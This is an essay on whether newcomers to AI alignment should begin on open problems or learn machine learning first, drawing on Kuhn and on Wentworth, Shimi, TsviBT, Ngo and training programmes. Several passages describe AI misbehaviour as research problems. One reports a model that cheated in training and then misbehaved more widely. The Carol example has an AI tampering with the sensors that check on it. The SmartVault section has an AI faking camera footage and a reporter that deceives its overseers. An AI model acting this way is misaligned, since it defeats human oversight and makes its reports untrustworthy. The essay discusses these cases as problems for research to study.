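# Should newcomers to AI alignment start on open problems or learn machine learning first?

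## The argument that a field without a paradigm cannot have a curriculum

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people want, including future systems more capable than the people who build them. Some of this research is empirical, meaning that researchers train or test AI models and observe how they behave. Some is conceptual, and uses mainly argument, definition and mathematics to study questions such as what it means for a machine to have a goal. Nearly all of today's AI comes from machine learning (ML), in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

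Alignment researchers give newcomers contradictory advice. The problems-first view is that newcomers should learn by working on alignment's open problems from the start. The ML-first view is that they should gain practical ML skill before, or instead of, tackling the field's foundational questions. People who hold the problems-first view often argue that alignment is pre-paradigmatic. *AI Risk Intro 2*, an online introduction to the subject, defines a pre-paradigmatic science as one that has not yet reached a consensus about what its subject matter is and how to approach it. If that describes alignment, they argue, nobody can yet write a curriculum for it.

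### Optics before Newton

A paradigm, in the sense used by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, is the set of shared problems, methods and standards that lets researchers in a field build on one another's work. According to Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), a paradigm begins with an achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that is impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. Students then learn the field from the same worked examples, which is why they seldom disagree about fundamentals afterwards. Textbooks explain the foundations, so researchers can start where the textbooks stop. Kuhn lists a claim to a place in the curriculum, along with specialist journals and societies, among the things that usually come with a group's first paradigm.

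Before Newton, no view of the nature of light was generally accepted. One school took light to be particles given off by bodies. Another took it to be a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and a third explained it by the medium's interaction with something the eye sent out. Each school focused on the phenomena its theory explained best. It patched its theory to fit the rest or left them for later. A writer on optics could take nothing for granted, so each one started again from the foundations, chose experiments fairly freely, and addressed much of the book to the other schools. Kuhn insists that these people were scientists and that Newton drew on their findings, but he thought their combined output was "something less than science".

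He adds that in such a period, every fact that might bear on the subject looks about as relevant as every other, so people collect whatever is easiest to find. Seventeenth-century natural histories recorded the warmth of dung heaps along with observations that later proved revealing. Almost none of the early histories of electricity mentioned that chaff, once drawn to a rubbed glass rod, bounces off again, a detail later scientists would have found useful because it was an example of electrical repulsion.

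### Wentworth's version

John Wentworth, in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), quoted Kuhn's passage on optics and said that it very much applied to alignment. Wentworth was a self-employed, grant-funded researcher working on the theory of agency, which asks what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. He was writing for people who might want to work the same way. He acknowledged that others enter the field through a mentor or a job at a research organisation, but did not cover those routes.

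He argued that alignment researchers lack both the answers and the right frames, meaning the concepts in which to state the problems. In 2021 he saw alignment as largely a problem that had not happened yet, on technology that nobody had invented yet. Finding the frames is therefore a central part of the job, and a newcomer cannot learn them beforehand. He thought it also followed that the field could use people who are not committed to the strategies of its senior researchers and organisations, because they can look at the whole and pick out the key problems for themselves. Nobody knows which combination of background knowledge is the right one, so he advised readers with a broad technical background to "take a stab at the problem and see how it goes".

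Without a shared frame, researchers have this freedom, but like the optical writers, they also have to put a great deal of effort into explaining why they chose their problem and tools and what success would look like. Wentworth regarded writing these explanations as part of the research, and as the way to get funded.

As a first exercise, Wentworth recommends what he calls the Hamming questions. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, asked the chemists he ate lunch with what the important problems in their field were, then which of those they were working on, and later why they were working on anything else. In the alignment version, newcomers write down the field's most important problems and how they are going to solve them. Wentworth thought the most common mistake among people entering the field was having no model of its main bottlenecks or of how their own work would relieve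 one. He guessed that a large majority of grant applicants with clear answers would be funded.

A newcomer can do this exercise without a teacher or a computer, but needs to know something about the problems and risks giving the same answer as every other beginner. Wentworth quotes Adam Shimi's remark that people who set out in a direction no one has tried mostly end up where everyone has already been. Wentworth's remedy is to "use your Pareto frontier", meaning to draw on knowledge, or a combination of kinds of knowledge, that others in the field do not have. He drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. He warns that if a new-seeming idea needs only programming and some experience of ML, somebody has probably had it already.

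That advice, like the rest of the post, assumes a reader with unusual knowledge to draw on. Wentworth says he wrote it mostly for people who already have the technical skills they need, which "probably means grad-level education". He does not ask for a doctorate, and he knows people who think less than a full undergraduate degree can be enough. He thought the field had recruited too many undergraduates, and he wanted older people with more experience. He gives a reading list so that newcomers can learn which strategies have already failed and enough jargon to make themselves understood. He had been a data scientist, and he spent about a year trying different things before he settled into the work and got his first grant. He also links to a comment by Steve Byrnes, another conceptual researcher, who took up alignment as a hobby alongside a full-time job and aimed only at minor contributions.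 Byrnes blogged about one set of original ideas that turned out to be bad before he found better ones.

School pupils and undergraduates get different advice. They could try a summer research project to learn what kinds of tools are useful, but they should mainly study. Wentworth's *Study Guide* recommends a wide range of subjects, including linear algebra, differential equations, convex optimisation, Bayesian probability, proofs, algorithms, causality, information theory, biology, economics, game theory and control theory. For linear algebra alone, he read three textbooks and took two courses, followed by two more on linear systems. He prefers breadth to depth, and suggests keeping ten to twenty hard problems in mind and trying each new tool on them. He considers hands-on experience with ML useful even for theorists, provided the course has them build the systems from scratch. He notes that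 he recommends more study than he expects most of his colleagues would, and that the guide largely reflects his own path.

In 2021, Wentworth advised people to learn a great deal of mathematics and science and then start on the hard problems without waiting for an alignment course. He put problems before study only in alignment itself, which his slogan about taking a stab at the problem does not make clear.

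### Shimi and TsviBT

Adam Shimi reached a similar practical conclusion in 2022 by a different argument. He compared alignment to curing a disease that has not appeared yet, so researchers cannot collect data on it or test drugs. He argued that the ordinary methods of science and engineering still help but lose the guarantees that make them safe to use without much thought, so the field should use every way of producing knowledge it can. He added that no current approach looked like a full solution, and that in the history of science, answers to hard problems have often come from many partial views, which someone may combine at the end. He wanted far more people working on alignment from far more angles.

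Shimi thought training programmes were working against this. Most placed newcomers under established researchers, and a newcomer who learns the field from a mentor also picks up the mentor's assumptions about what the problem is. He reported from his own teaching that courses built around a handful of methods produced people who knew the terms but had trouble contributing. He also listed mistaken beliefs about what conceptual research requires, including that a person must know all the previous literature, that they must master mathematics and philosophy, and that "You need to have an ML background". He thought newcomers could learn the relevant parts of ML along the way and work on approaches other than prosaic alignment, the attempt to align AI built with roughly today's methods. He thought ML-based work could be useful, but complained that ML researchers often carried over their usual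 methods without asking whether they still applied.

This argument is about how the field as a whole should spread its people across approaches, and it can be right about that while telling an individual very little. Ten people who each try something strange may serve the field well if one of them succeeds, even if the other nine would have learned more in an ordinary apprenticeship. Shimi's reasoning also covers only conceptual research. He set up the Refine incubator at the company Conjecture to act on that reasoning, and even there he planned for participants to begin with a short period of teaching, much of it on the history and philosophy of science.

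At AI Safety Camp, which Linda Linsefors started with co-founder Remmelt Ellen and which first ran in 2018, participants learn by working on a research project. An organiser could favour this approach without relying on Kuhn, simply because people tend to learn by doing.

*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (TsviBT, 2025) is the most uncompromising recent statement of this argument. It addresses people who want to work on aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. TsviBT, a pseudonymous researcher, has spent about a decade on the problem, partly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He thinks nobody is remotely close to knowing how to go about finding a solution. He suggests reading some of the less mathematical writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, and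 little else. "You cannot read the understanding that you need," he writes, because the field has neither solved its problems nor stated them well enough to give newcomers a list to study.

He prescribes the builder/breaker exercise instead of reading. One person proposes a way to align an AI, another finds a case where it fails, and they repeat. A newcomer can also play both roles. TsviBT wants beginners to do this five or ten times as much as they otherwise would, and with complete proposals instead of components. Someone who works on one component can assume that another component will handle the hard part, and never find out that none of them does.

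TsviBT says he wrote the advice in a day, "without evidence or justification", and does not know whether his own mentoring has worked. He tells people who mainly want a job that the guide is not for them. When a reader asked how an outsider could get started, he said he had suggested to perhaps ten people that they take some job and spend five hours a week on alignment from scratch. He did not know if that had worked for anyone, except possibly a few who ended up at the institute, himself included. The reader had also raised the option of working up through more ordinary technical research. TsviBT guessed that people who do so adopt their employer's opinions and lose the will to question the basics, but he called this speculation too.

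### From "no paradigm" to "no preparation"

If alignment has no paradigm, then no syllabus is authoritative, because nobody can promise that a person who finishes it will be ready. Preparation might still help a lot, because the lack of a paradigm affects only whether a teacher can certify a course, not whether a learner does better for having taken it.

Not knowing what alignment research will require does not settle how newcomers should prepare, since that premise has been used to support both a long list of things to study and a short one. Wentworth argues in the *Study Guide* that if the field's existing tools were good enough, someone would already understand the problem, so a student should build up a very large library of tools from other fields. TsviBT starts from the same ignorance and recommends a short reading list. Their advice is not directly opposed, because Wentworth mostly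 has other sciences in mind and TsviBT is mostly warning against the alignment literature. But Wentworth also wants newcomers to read a fair amount of that literature.

Kuhn's history doesn't support starting unprepared either. Before Benjamin Franklin, the study of electricity had almost as many theories as important experimenters. Some of them thought electricity was a fluid, so they tried to bottle it. This led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, which Kuhn doubts anyone exploring casually or at random would have found. Franklin's explanation of the jar then became the best argument for the theory that gave the field its first paradigm. The advance came from people who were committed to a partial and faulty view and pursued it vigorously. That fits Shimi's wish for many competing approaches, but fits less well with the idea that newcomers are most useful without commitments,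 since someone who joins an existing agenda may be more like the makers of the jar. Kuhn also notes that young sciences took many of their less obvious facts from established crafts such as medicine and metallurgy. ML engineering could plausibly supply such facts for alignment.

Kuhn made a more direct case for training in a 1959 talk, later published as "The Essential Tension". The psychologists at the conference had praised divergent thinking, the freedom to explore different directions, as the source of creativity. Kuhn replied that science depends equally on convergent thinking, which comes from long training in an accepted way of doing things. The philosopher of science Vasso Kindi explains why in *Thomas Kuhn and why radicals need tradition*. Researchers can't be surprised without expectations, and those who know precisely what to expect can tell when something has gone wrong, which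 is how a tradition's faults come to light. So in Kuhn's view, the people most firmly rooted in a tradition are the ones likely to break with it.

This does not by itself count against the problems-first view, because Kuhn was describing sciences that already have a tradition, and alignment has none. Kindi observes that where no norm has formed, there is nothing to overturn, only a scatter of mutually irrelevant speculations. That is a fair warning about what a field full of independent beginners might produce, but beginners still have no alignment tradition to train in. *Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science* (2024) adds that Kuhn's argument relies on assumptions that held for individuals working inside isolated disciplines. Alignment researchers borrow from several disciplines at once.

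Part of Kuhn's point does apply to those neighbouring disciplines, which have traditions of their own. Someone thoroughly trained in ML expects a model to behave in certain ways and can notice when it doesn't. An economist or a biologist has similar expectations about markets or cells. But such training might equally bring in the wrong frames, as Shimi feared mentors would. Kuhn gives no way to tell in advance which effect will be larger.

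The premise is also less secure than it was in 2021, because researchers now have far more capable systems to experiment on. A commenter on TsviBT's post listed recent results as examples of alignment research. In one, training a model in an environment full of chances to cheat made it misbehave more generally, unless the experimenters presented the cheating as acceptable. TsviBT replied that it barely makes sense to call such work alignment research, although some of it is good and helps make the risks clear to other people. He compared the field's task to reaching the moon starting from ancient Greek technology, and most current work to drawing nicer sketches of the moon. The two disagreed about what counts as alignment research. Empirical researchers do share methods that a course can teach. If those methods bear on the real problem, part of alignment already has a curriculum, and it consists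 largely of machine learning.

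## The case for learning machine learning first

Critics of the problems-first view think newcomers should learn machine learning first. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety career advice* (2023), written mostly for students and people early in their careers, was the main early statement of their case. Ngo thought most readers who had settled on alignment research and were not already ML researchers should prioritize empirical skill over the ideas taught in introductory alignment courses. He thought even those who preferred theory should plan to work with AI models regularly and learn the coding this takes.

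He told the many junior researchers who wanted to do "conceptual research" to assume that it is useless until it "cashes out in writing code or proving theorems", which they would have to do themselves. He thought a senior researcher with years of hands-on experience might be able to step back and think mainly about high-level solutions, but a beginner who planned to do that would predictably drift away from useful work. He made a partial exception for threat modelling, the study of how advanced AI might lead to catastrophe, though he found most of it too vague.

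Ngo counted theorems as well as experiments, so his advice did not simply favor experiments over mathematics. He listed alignment theory among the three most promising kinds of research. He wasn't optimistic that any particular line of it would succeed, and he thought the work required exceptional mathematical skill, a deep understanding of ML theory and good philosophical intuitions. But he noted that nobody could have guessed how much of biology the study of finches' beaks would end up explaining.

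### How much preparation

Ngo also told people to start quickly. In his experience, physicists and mathematicians overestimate the depth of deep learning, the branch of ML that uses large neural networks, and think they must spend a long time on its foundations. He said they could begin research with first-year undergraduate mathematics and fill the gaps as they went, provided they could code. He suggested reimplementing published papers and then trying to improve on their results. He also advised people to find out what they were good at by taking on a concrete project instead of only reading.

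An organiser of AI Safety Camp could agree with most of that. Both sides want beginners to learn by doing, and they differ mainly over which problems to start with. Ngo favours problems where beginners soon find out whether they are making progress, while Wentworth and TsviBT favour the problems that matter most, even if beginners get no feedback for a long time.

Ngo gave similar advice about AI governance, where no one needs to train a model. He told newcomers to become expert in one narrow topic, such as how to detect data centres, and thought they might write something new about it within six months. He thought broad strategy could come later and called starting with it "a bad plan". His distrust of junior conceptual research seems to come from this general belief that people develop good high-level judgement through detailed knowledge.

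Other ML-first advice delayed original research for much longer. *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering*, a self-study guide from about 2022, sets out seven levels of at least 100 to 200 hours each. Readers start with the arguments about AI risk, then learn programming, ML and deep learning. They build a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and reimplement at least five papers. Original experiments come last, and a complete beginner studying ten hours a week would take more than a year to reach them. The author was not yet a research engineer and had compiled the guide from other guides and conversations.

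### Why begin with experiments?

Beginners who test an idea with an experiment usually find out whether it worked, which they may never do by argument alone. Connor Leahy, the head of Conjecture, has argued that people who reason in the abstract for long get confused unless they keep checking their ideas against the world.

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* also argues that progress in aligning deep learning systems will probably come from experiment, because nearly all progress in deep learning has come that way, often through crude hacks and intuition. The argument was aimed at Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had moved to a highly mathematical research programme. But Ngo, who also preferred experiments, named that programme among the theoretical work that excited him most.

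The history may not apply to safety work. People can usually measure whether they have made a model more capable, but they may be unable to measure whether they have made it safe if the danger is that a capable system will hide what it is doing.

Ngo and a commenter discussed this difficulty under Ngo's post. Ngo recommended research on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. The commenter thought a new researcher would gain most by asking what assumptions debate needs, noticing that these are the hard part, and working on them instead. Nobody had a principled argument for how far one could push debate before it became dangerous, and the commenter thought existing work on debate had almost no chance of producing one. Ngo answered that a method only has to align an AI that can then solve the problem for its successor: "We need to get to the moon,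 not to Andromeda." The commenter replied that they still had no idea when debate would become dangerous.

Much of the case for learning ML first depends on whether early alignment methods only have to hold up for a while. If so, researchers can learn a lot of what they need by watching how the methods behave. But if researchers must know beforehand where a method will break, a newcomer who has become good at running debate experiments may have learned the easier part of the work.

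Kuhn's history gives the ML-first side some support. If a paradigm has to start from an achievement, researchers need to solve some problems before their field can have one, and they can more easily agree that a problem is solved when they can test the answer. Ngo hoped for something like this from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network functions internally. He thought it could move all of ML from studying only inputs and outputs towards studying what happens in between. But the first problems that researchers solve convincingly may not be the ones that matter.

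### What mentors and employers look for

Other people also find it hard to tell whether conceptual work is any good. After three years without results, a funder has no obvious way to tell whether a researcher will eventually produce something important. One defender of slow, confused thinking pointed out that Einstein took about ten years to develop special relativity from his first inkling of it, but most people who spend ten years without results don't go on to make a comparable discovery. Experienced researchers can misjudge such work too. Ngo listed Wentworth's own theoretical programme, on natural abstractions, among those that newcomers overrate, and linked to two critiques. A commenter noted that both critiques described the programme's core intuitions as promising, and Ngo agreed to edit the entry.

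Practical ML skill is easier to check. *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* draws on conversations with people at most of the organisations then doing empirical safety research, including Anthropic, DeepMind, Redwood Research and Conjecture. They all said that being able to read a recent paper and implement it efficiently was a sign of a strong engineering candidate.

Newcomers also have to impress mentors, who are scarce. Ngo called alignment "mentorship-constrained" and told people with little research experience to make finding the best possible mentor their main priority, outside alignment if necessary. MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). It has also become more selective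 about mentors, accepting 27% of those who applied for winter 2026.

In late 2025, MATS staff said that a growing number of mentors care mainly about how well people carry out research, generally in ML, rather than how much they know about AI safety strategy. The staff were happy with this and reported that participants' technical ability had risen steadily. They also said that many of the mentors their critics admired thought people could learn strategy and research taste on the job.

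One of those critics, who hires for Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong, thought the typical participant had become worse. The critic said that half of the participants could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk, though MATS staff disputed this. The critic also argued that a falling acceptance rate is not a sign of rising quality, because a programme that leads to well-paid ML jobs will attract more people who mainly want such a job. That argument seems right. The figures show that newcomers without ML skills face stiff competition for mentors, but not that mentors are choosing the skills alignment most needs.

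People who want to start with conceptual work have trouble finding a place. One would-be applicant with no doctorate and no coding skills had hoped for a mentor who would let them think, write and be challenged until they had a thesis worth pursuing, but most mentors seemed to want to test very specific hypotheses. There are exceptions, including a MATS mentor who deliberately picked people happy to "sit around and think" for the whole programme.

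The same MATS staff thought mentors might value strategic knowledge more again as AI replaced or assisted the people who mainly run experiments. They also thought demand might rise for people with theoretical ideas once AI agents made those ideas easier to test. If so, newcomers will gain more from learning which experiments are worth running than from learning to write experimental code.

### Alice and Bob

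Wentworth thinks this kind of selection has led the field astray. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), he retells the joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because "this is where the light is". He uses "streetlighting" to mean working on problems because they are easy rather than because they matter most, and he believes the large majority of AI safety researchers do it.

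He imagines two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who enter the field through a programme such as MATS or AI Safety Camp. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows when people cannot check for themselves. Bob spends his on debate. Alice learns why her problem is hard, correctly realises that she cannot make progress on it, and leaves for technical governance. Bob gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on. Funders keep paying him because they can see that he has produced something, though they can hardly measure whether it helps humanity survive. After enough people like Alice and Bob have passed through the field, most of the remaining researchers are working on easy problems.

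Ngo recommends fast feedback because people learn from it, but it also affects who stays and what they work on. A comment under Ngo's post lends this some support. In it, an independent researcher who had quit a job and spent six months building skills expected people to "gravitate strongly toward more empirical research areas" once they realised how hard it was to work without feedback, especially small-scale interpretability, where the tools and examples already existed. The researcher offered this as practical guidance rather than a complaint.

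Wentworth also thinks people flinch from hard problems. His third character, Carol, notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, leaving them unable to detect problems or learn from them. She briefly wonders whether a solution could work without accurate sensor feedback, but she sees nowhere to start. Within seconds she goes back to an easier problem, and she finds reasons for doing so afterwards. A newcomer who has learned to look for fast feedback might be especially likely to react this way, since Carol's problem is hard because the feedback fails.

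As in 2021, he wants people to arrive well prepared. His standard is now roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, and he doubts that a doctorate in ML gives people comparable general skill. He explained in the comments that people who begin to make progress on the hard problems usually do so by noticing an analogy with something they already know and borrowing its tools. In effect, he objects that the ML-first route requires too little preparation, and the wrong kind.

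### The replies to Wentworth

The story of Alice and Bob does not show that Bob is wasting his time. Wentworth acknowledges that, on this model, the easy problems could be the right ones, but he assumes they mostly aren't and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. Another premise of the story is that Alice is right about having no traction. One commenter thought this far too confident, because nobody has proved either her problem or Bob's unsolvable, and people often give up at the first apparent hurdle.

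The AI researcher Leo Gao agreed that most work on aligning today's kind of AI was streetlighting, but disagreed that the whole field had gone wrong. He compared Wentworth to the language researchers who dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching unrelated to real understanding. The networks did have many of the faults they described, but still turned out to be major progress. Gao guessed that at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading ML conference, were useless for building AGI, yet the field was advancing alarmingly fast.

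Wentworth replied that the most popular alignment work was bad. He proposed judging a result by whether it would still be relevant once people had solved the rest of the problem in ways nobody can yet predict. Gao answered that popularity had been a poor guide in AI too, since many academics had disliked GPT-2, an early language model that now looks important. He thought interpretability might pass Wentworth's test. Wentworth largely agreed, and said interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the world had about ten times as much time as it seemed to have. He considered most of the other empirical work Gao listed basically useless for aligning AI much smarter than people. But even by his standards, a newcomer who begins with neural networks is not necessarily choosing easy problems over important ones.

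Some of the objections came from theorists. Wentworth had praised ILIAD, a conference on the theory of alignment, for bringing together people who could make progress on the hard problems. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of its organisers, called blanket dismissals of mainstream work unfair and uninformed, and warned that they made it harder to win support for theory. He quoted Adam Shai, who disagrees with much of the mainstream approach but thinks that people like himself have to demonstrate their alternative or do the work better. Shai said that people can easily fool themselves with philosophically beautiful ideas, and that one of the main ways to check such ideas is to make them concrete in an experiment or model. Conceptual researchers, too, may be choosing problems for comfort if they are drawn to ones where nobody can show their answer to be wrong.

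Whether the order of learning matters depends partly on how easily people change direction later. One commenter had watched empirical researchers discuss how their work might fail, and found that they were often willing to change direction when someone engaged with the details. In this commenter's view, conceptual critics too often repeated the same high-level objection without reading the papers. Wentworth expected almost nobody to do anything useful in response to such criticism, because the people he had in mind would have to think in entirely different ways. If the commenter is right, a newcomer loses little by learning ML first and taking on the harder questions later. Neither offered evidence beyond personal experience.

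In January 2026, *Deeper reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 Review* asked for more thorough and critical assessments of the leading posts in LessWrong's annual review, in which users look back at the year's best posts. Three users reviewed Wentworth's post. The first argued that much of what he calls streetlighting is correctly prioritising problems by how much progress people can make on them. This reviewer also said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants, but accepted that streetlighting is sometimes a problem and that AI companies have incentives to think alignment is easy. The second disliked the armchair psychology and saw no insight in a proposal to recruit smarter people. The third found the account of flinching insightful, but thought people with well-developed curiosity and research taste could do great alignment work without directly trying to solve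 the whole problem.

Tractability does matter, especially for beginners, who may learn little from a year on a problem nobody can make progress on. But it justifies Bob's choice only if there is some reason to think his results are relevant to the problem that matters. Wentworth's test at least requires such a reason, and a newcomer could apply it to a small ML project as well as to a theory.

### Does alignment have a paradigm now?

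Wentworth had hoped that alignment would become paradigmatic and then progress much faster. By December 2024 he called that hope "basically dead". He granted that there had been "some degree of paradigm formation", but thought it had formed mostly around the wrong problems. Someone replying to Gietelink Oldenziel likewise described a field increasingly dominated by a "prosaic paradigm", and worried that foundational research would struggle to attract people and money. TsviBT, giving advice in November 2025, still treated alignment as a problem that nobody knows how to approach.

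*How hard a problem is alignment?* is much more optimistic. It says researchers have made real progress in aligning large language models, explains why some earlier worries do not apply to them, and guesses that 10–20% of the work might be done. Its author still doubts that the field will finish in time, and wants the field's growth rate to more than double. The 10–20% estimate makes sense only if people know roughly what the whole job is, and TsviBT denies that they do.

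Besides shared methods, empirical alignment research now has mentors, at MATS for example, who seem to know what kind of skill they want. That is much of what Kuhn meant by a paradigm, but people who think this paradigm has formed around the wrong problems still have no established way to prepare. A physics doctoral student who commented on Wentworth's post wanted to help but had no research ideas yet. The student's only lead was to apply to MATS, which sounded to them like "a great way to end up doing streetlight research". Someone replied that the first step was probably to keep the existing field from influencing them too much and to think the problems through from scratch with the tools they already had.

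## What happened when newcomers were put straight onto open problems

In 2022, Wentworth and Shimi each trained newcomers in the way they had argued for. AI Safety Camp had been putting people to work on research projects since 2018. Most of the evidence on the results comes from the organisers, and nobody tracked similar people who spent the same months studying, for comparison.

### Wentworth's group at MATS

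Wentworth trained about a dozen people through MATS in the summer of 2022. That September he described the results in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), which he labelled "highly subjective and tentative personal impressions". He was responding to a proposal that funders should back almost everyone who wants to try alignment research, as venture capitalists back many start-ups in the hope that a few succeed. Wentworth thought this would fail because newcomers mostly start with the same few ideas. He guessed that about 75% of those who come from ML first propose some version of training an AI to help align AI, for example by having it interpret another AI's internals or point out problems in another AI's plans. More theoretical newcomers tend to reinvent schemes in which a machine infers what humans want from how they behave, which was also Wentworth's own first bad idea.

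Wentworth estimated, from what he called very limited data, that most newcomers take about five years to go from their first idea to plausibly useful work. He thought they could get there much faster by looking for holes in their own plans, so his programme had them practise this a lot. Participants argued in teams and did group exercises similar to builder/breaker. They spent two days learning to predict what Wentworth would say about a plan, and a third day doing the same for Yudkowsky. Wentworth also encouraged them to switch to new problems and strategies, and most did so several times.

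### A round of builder/breaker

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain the builder/breaker exercise in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary building called the SmartVault. An AI controls the vault's machinery and has to protect a diamond from thieves. People can watch the room through a camera, but many of the AI's plans are too complicated for them to follow.

The builder proposes training the AI on human judgements. The AI predicts what the camera would show after each possible plan, people rate some of the predicted footage, and the AI learns to pick plans whose footage they would rate highly. The breaker points out that the best-rated plan might tamper with the camera or swap the diamond for a fake, since the footage would look perfect and people would approve.

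The builder could add more cameras, but a more capable AI might fool those too. An AI that can predict what a tampered camera will show must, in some sense, know about the tampering. A better revision is therefore to add a component, called the reporter, that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on simple cases where they can tell what happened, and hope it will still answer truthfully when they can't.

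The breaker replies that training might instead produce a reporter that gives whatever answer a person watching the footage would give. This imitator and an honest reporter give the same answers on the simple cases, so the training data doesn't favor the honest one. But on the hard cases, the imitator will answer that the diamond is safe whenever the footage would fool a person.

The builder might next ask someone to operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then supply the true answers. These answers would catch a reporter that only imitates the onlookers. But a reporter could still pass by reasoning from the footage as well as any human could, and that reporter would miss a trick that relied on physics no human understands.

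Under these rules, the breaker needs only one possible failure, however unlikely, as long as the AI's answer is clearly wrong and the AI knows it is wrong. Christiano and colleagues chose this strict standard because they fear a method that works on human-level AI could break down soon afterwards, with little warning. Abram Demski, another conceptual researcher, describes the game in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* as a way to map the possibilities and mark the regions that won't work.

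The exercise gives beginners quick feedback on conceptual work, but the feedback is more reliable when the breaker finds a counterexample than when none turns up, because a weak breaker may have missed one.

### Did it save three years?

Wentworth's impression was that the programme had saved the median participant about three of the five years. By the end, he thought, their project ideas were about as good as those of a typical person three years further along.

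He judged these ideas himself after teaching the participants to predict his judgements, so they may have learned which ideas he would dislike rather than become better researchers. He had tried to guard against this by giving little direct feedback on their ideas and keeping his views separate from theirs. He reported that when he disagreed with one participant, they replied "yup, that's what my John model said", which suggests that this person, at least, could predict his opinion without adopting it. But Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, suspected that too many people had trained themselves to imitate Yudkowsky, and that this had harmed the field.

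The statistician Radford Neal warned that the standard objection to an idea might be wrong, and that a newcomer who kept hearing it from a mentor would be less likely to notice. Wentworth answered that he wanted people to find the flaws themselves, preferably with peers whose judgement they would readily question. Another commenter feared that researchers were dropping ideas because nobody could guarantee they would work, and might end up with only underdeveloped ones. Wentworth replied that a plan that fails at the first surprise will fail in practice, and that a counterexample often represents a whole class of failures.

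The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger questioned whether the ideas were bad. He thought the proposals to use AI to help align AI were reasonable directions, but that they were "entire research topics unto themselves" rather than solutions. If he is right, a newcomer who proposes one of them has less to unlearn than Wentworth thought, and mainly needs to find a narrower question within it. One commenter who had done Wentworth's exercise at a conference drew a similar lesson: "my research ideas were actually research topics, instead of ideas."

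Hubinger's objection matters for the estimate because both the five-year and three-year figures depend on which ideas count as useful. Wentworth told another critic that in a preparadigmatic field, nobody can prove beyond doubt that an approach will fail. For the same reason, nobody could check his figures without first settling much of what alignment researchers disagree about. Wentworth suggested that programmes could track how often people switch projects, but warned that the measure would stop working if people aimed for it. Switching shows that people are changing their minds, though they could be moving from one bad idea to another.

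### Refine

Refine, Shimi's incubator at Conjecture, had the more demanding goal of producing researchers with their own agendas, radically different from existing ones. Five people took part for three months in 2022. They had no assigned mentors, but Shimi gave them feedback on their ideas.

In *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi scored the result as zero out of five. Two participants were pursuing their own research, but it wasn't radically different from established approaches. A third was still working out a direction. The fourth had found a neglected opportunity in field-building (work that helps other people do alignment research). The fifth felt they needed more skills before working on alignment directly.

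By other measures the programme went well. The group published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, some of which Shimi found exciting. All five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers thought participants had a deep understanding of the problem by the end, though others gave negative feedback. Some of the five were already working in alignment when they arrived.

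Shimi blamed the result partly on recruitment. He had advertised on websites and chat groups popular with rationalists and effective altruists, the communities that most alignment researchers came from, so he was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strictly for people who wanted to start conceptual work immediately, could cope with the strain of independent research, had ideas of their own, and could make mistakes and learn from them. Most of the five did well on these traits, but each had at least one to improve.

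His third explanation was that the programme had done too little early on to help participants build a detailed model of the alignment problem. They had mostly discussed a couple of theoretical frameworks and received comments on their ideas. He now thought they should have started by working out how their research was supposed to help, finding as many flaws as possible in models of alignment, and taking "a sweeping tour of the state of the art". He called these "necessary first steps" towards doing worthwhile conceptual research quickly. He had complained that newcomers think they must know all the previous literature, so this was a notable concession, because even a tour that covers much less than that is a kind of course.

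He had also come to doubt the goal of creating researchers with new agendas, because it leaves them to work out what would solve alignment. He thought that might make sense if there were plenty of time, or if he had no ideas of his own, but he had a plan and wanted to work on it. He did not intend to run another cohort, and thought MATS and other programmes were now doing much of what he had started Refine to do.

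The score of zero is weak evidence about whether the approach works. Shimi was writing only weeks after the programme ended, and if Wentworth is right that newcomers need about five years, three months was too short to expect a radical new agenda. The group also had only five participants. Even if each had a one-in-four chance of succeeding, all five would fail nearly a quarter of the time. The result does count against the hope that a few months of freedom and feedback will reliably turn promising people into founders of new research programmes.

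### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp has run for much longer, and its organisers have changed their minds about who should choose the problems. At the first camp, people who already knew the field proposed topics and formed teams around them. Later camps admitted people who had spent less time thinking about what to work on, but the teams still chose their own topics, and the organisers could find a suitable mentor for only a few teams. In 2022, the organisers began asking mentors to propose open problems, and newcomers applied to work on them.

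Ellen explained this history in a comment on *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, a review by an independent alignment researcher who had interviewed participants and mentors. Ellen said the new format was meant to serve mentors better. The reviewer suspected it was also meant to solve the problem that some teams "just didn't pick good projects and ran into trouble". In the early results, about three mentors were slightly negative and three were somewhat to very positive, and at least half the teams ended up exploring something other than what their mentor had planned.

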